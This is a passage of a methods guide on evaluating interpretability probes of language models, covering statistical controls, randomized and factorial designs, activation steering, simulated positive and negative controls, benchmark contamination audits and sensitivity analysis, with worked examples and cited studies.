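Repeated measurements can correct for random noise in a control signal, but they can't show how far output confidence is from the model's real uncertainty. Evaluators can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a test that suits their claim. They need only a fair comparison of predictions to show that a probe helps catch errors, but to show that it measures something other than uncertainty, they need a design that separates the two before they measure anything.

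### Comparing predictions on new answers

To test the practical claim, an evaluator fits one predictor to the existing signals and another to the existing signals plus the probe, then compares them on held-out answers. The baseline should include everything the operator could easily get, including repeated readings of the existing signals. The comparison should also match how the operator will use the scores. Suppose an operator in the running example can check one answer in ten and wants to find the worst tenth of errors. Suppose also that the control signal has a reliability of 0.7 and all the variables are normally distributed.

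| Signals used to choose answers | Share of the worst errors caught |
|---|---|
| One reading of output uncertainty | 32.5% |
| One reading and the probe | 34.8% |
| Two readings | 35.2% |
| Two readings and the probe | 36.1% |

The probe helps, but slightly less than a second reading would. An operator who already has two readings must decide whether another 0.9 percentage points justify adding a probe.

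Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a version of this comparison for activations. They train one probe on the baseline joined to the activations and another on the baseline joined to a row of zeros, then subtract the second probe's held-out performance from the first's. Researchers had more often trained a probe on the activations alone and subtracted the baseline's score, which penalizes the activations for lacking information the baseline already provides.

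The change altered the results for RoBERTa, an older language model. The usual comparison suggested that information about a word's part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while information from the context remains.

When performance is the negative of log-loss, the gain measures information in bits, but only the information that a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can use. In the earlier example of a curved relation, the model's uncertainty determines the probe score exactly, yet a linear predictor would still gain 0.29 bits from the probe. A noisy baseline also creates a gain. In the running example, the probe adds 0.037 bits to one reading of output uncertainty, even though output uncertainty is all the probe measures. Both gains are real improvements in prediction and would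 appear in any amount of held-out data, but neither is evidence of a separate construct.

### Random assignment

A false unique effect can arise only when the control is imperfect and the construct behind it is correlated with the thing under study. Random assignment prevents this by removing the correlation.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether faulty reasoning steps cause errors beyond those that come from uncertainty. For each problem, the evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether to insert a faulty step into the model's reasoning. Let A be 1 if the step is there and 0 if not, and let T be the model's uncertainty about the original problem. The coin has no connection with T, so r_AT is zero. With A in place of the probe, the numerator of the false partial correlation is

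r_AT r_YT (1 − a) = 0

for any reliability a. The evaluator doesn't need to control for uncertainty at all, though doing so can make the estimate more precise.

Any control signal should come from the original problem. Inserting a faulty step may make the model less certain, in which case controlling for confidence measured after the insertion would remove part of the effect.

Random assignment also makes a noisy signal more useful. Random noise averages out in a large group, so even a poor measure of uncertainty can show whether the inserted steps changed the model's average uncertainty. If the steps raise the average probe score but leave average uncertainty unchanged, the probe is responding to something else. Proxy error remains a risk because the steps might change real uncertainty in a way the signal doesn't capture, so the evaluator should check several measures.

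The experiment shows how the probe responds to inserted steps. The probe may respond differently to mistakes a model makes on its own, so it also needs to be tested on those.

### Matched pairs and matched scores

By using matched pairs, researchers can hold difficulty constant without measuring it. For example, Goel and colleagues compared each arithmetic problem with a corrupted copy of itself.

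Matching different answers on a measured score is much weaker. Suppose the evaluator in the running example finds pairs of answers with exactly the same output uncertainty but probe scores two standard deviations apart. On average, the answer with the higher probe score will have real uncertainty 0.87 standard deviations higher, because its output uncertainty is more likely to have come out too low by chance. Its errors will be 0.52 standard deviations more severe on average. That is 0.26 per standard deviation of probe score, the same as the false regression slope, so perfect matching on the noisy score removes no more bias than regression did.

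Statisticians have found the same problem in studies of medical and social programmes. Lockwood and McCaffrey (2016), in *Matching and Weighting With Functions of Error-Prone Covariates for Causal Inference*, warn that matching can fail when groups differ on something that researchers can measure only with error. *Propensity score-based estimators with multiple error-prone covariates* gives the example of interviews in which people under-report stigmatized behaviour. Adjusting for their answers can't balance the groups on what they actually did. According to *Covariate balancing with measurement error* (2024), the bias remains however large the sample grows.

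Evaluators often compare whole sets of questions, such as those a model may have seen in training and those it hasn't. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes that someone who has only the text should be unable to tell which set a question came from. Randomly choosing which questions to put in the training data meets this requirement exactly, but only the model's developer can do it. A newly written set that matches the old one in difficulty and length meets it approximately. Comparing questions from before and after the model's training cutoff usually fails, because topics and vocabulary change. An evaluator can check any pair of sets by training a classifier to tell them apart from the text alone.

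### Varying one factor at a time

A factorial design combines two or more factors so that every combination occurs equally often. To separate faulty steps from uncertainty, an evaluator could write questions about familiar and obscure facts and insert a faulty step into a random half of each group. Obscurity and faulty steps are then uncorrelated. Discarding cases until two measured signals are uncorrelated doesn't make the factors themselves uncorrelated, as an earlier section explained.

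*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) used a factorial design to study probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by taking a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtracting its average activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each type, paired every test framing with every ordinary-use framing to make 36 pairs, and put the same task text inside every framing.

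The choice of framing determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between probe score and the logarithm of model size was 0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another, even though both pairs used the same announcement of a test. In all, 21 pairs gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. Differences between the models explained only 0.8 percent of the variance in scores.

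Adding framings would improve reliability much more than adding test questions. Noël estimates that a comparison using one pair of framings has a reliability of 0.018, and that unlimited questions would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Researchers who use only one pair can't detect this unreliability, however carefully they control for other signals.

### Changing the activations

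A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether an internal state affects the output, researchers can change the activations directly and measure how the output changes. This gives causal evidence that regression on observed scores cannot provide, but the intervention may affect more than the construct they meant to change.

A comparison with arbitrary changes is therefore essential. Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of a small language model from scratch, with eight random seeds each. One version was standard, one could learn to remove the part of each attention head's output that aligned with the head's own value vector, and one could remove a part along a fixed arbitrary direction. Removing the aligned part lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats compared with the standard version, while the arbitrary removal made no detectable difference. In a direct comparison,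 the losses of the two removal versions differed by 0.0040 nats (p = 0.0018). These versions may have removed different amounts, so direction may not be the only difference between them.

Interventions can also produce plausible but wrong numbers. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures of this kind from one research programme on how models refuse harmful requests. Some involve interventions, and others involve projections, which measure how much of one direction lies within a set of other directions. The table shows four of the six.

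| Apparent result | Actual cause | Evidence of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal has nothing to do with the model's moral directions | Activations at the decision token vary along too few directions for the test to work | Known moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random-direction cutoff of 0.557 |
| Model components contribute three times the actual change in activations | The calculation left out a normalization step | Shares that should have added up to 1 added up to 3.05 |
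| Adding harmful content affects Llama's refusal much more than removing it does, as if refusal were a latch | The intervention came after Llama had already decided | The asymmetry score fell from 0.82 to −0.28 at an earlier layer |
| Reasoning can push GPT-OSS towards refusal but never away from it | The requests used to test the second direction already produced refusals nearly every time | A stronger, graded series of prompts reversed 6 of 10 refusals |

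The first row shows why a test needs a positive control, meaning a case where the effect is known to exist. The known moral directions should have passed easily but scored lower than random directions, so a low score for refusal was no evidence that refusal and morality were unrelated.

Reblitz-Richardson also reports a control that overturned an earlier finding. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a "harmfulness" direction had seemed to reverse 23 percent of its replies. In a later test on 100 prompts, pushes along that direction reversed none, while random pushes of the same size reversed as many as 61 or 83 percent, depending on the size. The share of reversed replies was therefore a poor measure of effects specific to harmfulness. The Gemma 4 steering result in an earlier section needs the same comparison with random pushes before anyone can attribute it specifically to stated confidence.

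These examples come from one programme and four models, and most of the failures occurred in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that a list of caught mistakes can't show how many went unnoticed.

### A noisy copy of the control construct

Evaluators who can't run a new experiment can still test their analysis with simulated signals. The most direct test replaces the probe with a fake score that measures only the construct behind the control signal. In the running example, with every variable standardized, the steps are:

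1. Assume a value for a, the share of the variance in the control signal that comes from real uncertainty. Start with 0.7.
2. For each answer, draw a value of real uncertainty that is consistent with its control signal and error severity: T = 0.72Z + 0.24Y + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.26.
3. Make a fake probe score from T alone, with the same correlation to the control signal as the real probe: X = 0.8T + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.36.
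4. Run the complete analysis on the fake score. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times, then try other values of a, recalculating the weights each time.

The fake scores have an average partial correlation with error severity of 0.22 when a is 0.7, 0.13 when it is 0.8, and 0.06 when it is 0.9. The real probe's partial correlation is 0.22, so it does better than a noisy copy only if a is above 0.7. This is the same threshold reliability that the formula gives, but the simulation also works for analyses with ranks, bins or right-or-wrong outcomes, where the formula is only approximate. The simulation is also a much harder test to pass than shuffling the labels.

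The simulation should include uncertainty about its inputs, which made a large difference in Braun's work on benchmark contamination. His method trains probes to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions and subtracts an estimate of how well the text alone separates them. His significance test initially treated that estimate as exact. When he recalculated the estimate with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test's chance results. Allowing for this variation raised his one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

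Braun's earlier simulations missed the problem because they gave the method the exact variable that made the questions differ, but with real text the method had only a proxy. An evaluator running the noisy-copy test should draw *a* from its plausible range instead of fixing it at one convenient value, and include proxy error in that range.

### An injected effect of known size

A null result means little if the analysis would have missed a real effect. To test for this, an evaluator can add the same new random variable to the fake probe score and the outcome, scaled to give the smallest unique effect worth finding. The share of runs in which the analysis reports an effect is its detection rate. The share that report an effect without the added variable is its false positive rate.

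Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, did something similar for an audit of benchmark contamination, which tests whether a model does better on a question's published wording than on private rewrites with the same answer. They planted a ten-point advantage in simulated audits of 200 questions. The main confidence interval detected it in 96 percent of audits of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and in all audits of ARC-Challenge, a science test. But their full rule for claiming contamination, which also allowed for differences caused by rewriting, detected it in only 5 and 11 percent, respectively. The audit found no contamination in five real models, but at these detection rates the full rule could easily have missed a substantial amount.

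Simulated effects may also differ from real ones, so Opoku and Banahene contaminated four small models by training them on the published wording of 100 arithmetic problems. Compared with problems left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the published wording and by 19 points on rewrites that were not in the training data. The audit could therefore detect only the 6-point difference. They estimate that it missed 76 percent of the effect, with an interval from 50 to 113 percent.

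A positive control must itself be checked. In the researchers' first attempt to contaminate a model with science questions, the training text ended in the letter of the right answer, but the test scored the full text of each option. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The researchers had decided in advance how much accuracy had to rise for the contamination to count as successful, so they did not use this attempt to test the audit. Without that rule, they might have reported that the audit correctly found nothing.

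### A negative control

A negative control is a case where the claimed effect can't exist but the suspected flaw in the analysis still can. Opoku and Banahene wrote 100 questions that no model could have seen, gave each a version in the style of a published benchmark, and rewrote it twice. In one form of the audit, two models scored 8.8 points higher on the benchmark-style version of the science questions. An auditor who found that gap on a real benchmark might have blamed contamination.

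The size of the control set also matters. In another form of the audit, one model scored 8.8 points lower on the benchmark-style version of only 40 control questions. The confidence interval for that difference included zero, and subtracting the figure as if it were exact would have produced a false finding of contamination. Opoku and Banahene recommend using at least as many control questions as audited ones.

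If an evaluator claims that a probe detects false premises, questions whose premises are all true are a suitable negative control. On those questions, the probe shouldn't predict errors beyond what the model's uncertainty already predicts. If its partial correlation is still 0.22, detecting false premises can't explain it. A value near zero would be encouraging, provided that output confidence measures uncertainty equally badly for questions with true premises and questions with false ones.

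### How strong would an omitted influence have to be?

Threshold reliability concerns a single construct that the evaluator has already named. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, provide a more general calculation for any influence missing from a regression. It requires only the t-value of the coefficient and the regression's degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of cases minus the number of predictors. Let

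f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom).

Their robustness value is

½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²].

An omitted influence could reduce the coefficient to zero if it explained this share of the remaining variance in both the probe and the outcome, but not if it explained less of both.

In the running example, f is 0.23 and the robustness value is 0.205. Increasing the sample from 1,000 answers to 100,000 would raise the t-value from about 7 to about 73, but the robustness value would stay the same, so an omitted influence of the same strength would still remove the whole effect.

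The robustness value is easy to misread when an omitted influence is much more closely related to one variable than to the other. Here, the real uncertainty that the control signal did not capture explains 35 percent of the remaining variance in the probe but only 10 percent of that in error severity. Someone could therefore correctly argue that no omitted influence explains 20 percent of the variance in error severity, even though the effect is false. For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett also report the worst case, an influence that explains all the remaining variance in the outcome. To account for the whole effect, it would need to explain only 5 percent of the remaining variance in the probe, the square of the partial correlation.

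These percentages can be easier to judge when compared with a measured signal. *sensemakr*, by Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, describes software that calculates how much bias an omitted influence would cause if it were, for example, half as strong as a variable already in the regression. Here, the missing part of uncertainty explains 43 percent as much variance in the probe as output uncertainty does, and 29 percent as much in error severity once the probe is in the regression. An influence much weaker than the existing control could therefore produce the entire result. The method also covers several omitted influences acting together and curved relations that the regression left out, but it can't determine whether such an influence exists.

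### Reviewing the running example as a submitted study

Suppose a team submits the running example as a study of 10,000 independent answers. The team claims that the model's activations contain information about error severity that its uncertainty lacks, and it reports four results.

| Reported evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A partial correlation of 0.22, more than 20 standard errors from zero | The probe adds to one reading of output uncertainty |
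| An increase in held-out explained variance from 25.2 to 29.0 percent | The probe improves prediction over that reading |
| A partial correlation near zero with shuffled labels | The procedure doesn't find effects in random labels |
| A change in error severity after steering along the probe's direction | Activations along that direction affect errors |

A probe that measured only uncertainty could produce all four. A reviewer can calculate a threshold reliability of 0.7 from the reported correlations, and should ask whether the measure of output uncertainty is more reliable than that.

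The team could first measure output uncertainty again with a paraphrased prompt. In this example, the two readings correlate at 0.70, and together they explain 29.6 percent of the variance without the probe. At that reliability, the noisy-copy test gives a partial correlation of 0.22, the same as the real probe's. The steering experiment needs random directions of equal size for comparison, and even an effect specific to the tested direction would not show that the direction represents uncertainty.

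To support the original claim, the team would need a new experiment. They could insert mild or severe errors at random, check that the two groups have the same average uncertainty on several measures, and test whether the probe score is higher for severe errors. They should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter and confirm that the experiment could detect it.

Until then, the data would justify this wording: "Adding the probe to one reading of output uncertainty raised the explained variance in error severity from 25.2 to 29.0 percent on held-out answers. Adding a second reading instead of the probe raised it to 29.6 percent. Measurement error in output uncertainty could account for the probe's entire partial correlation, so these results do not show that the probe measures anything other than the model's uncertainty."
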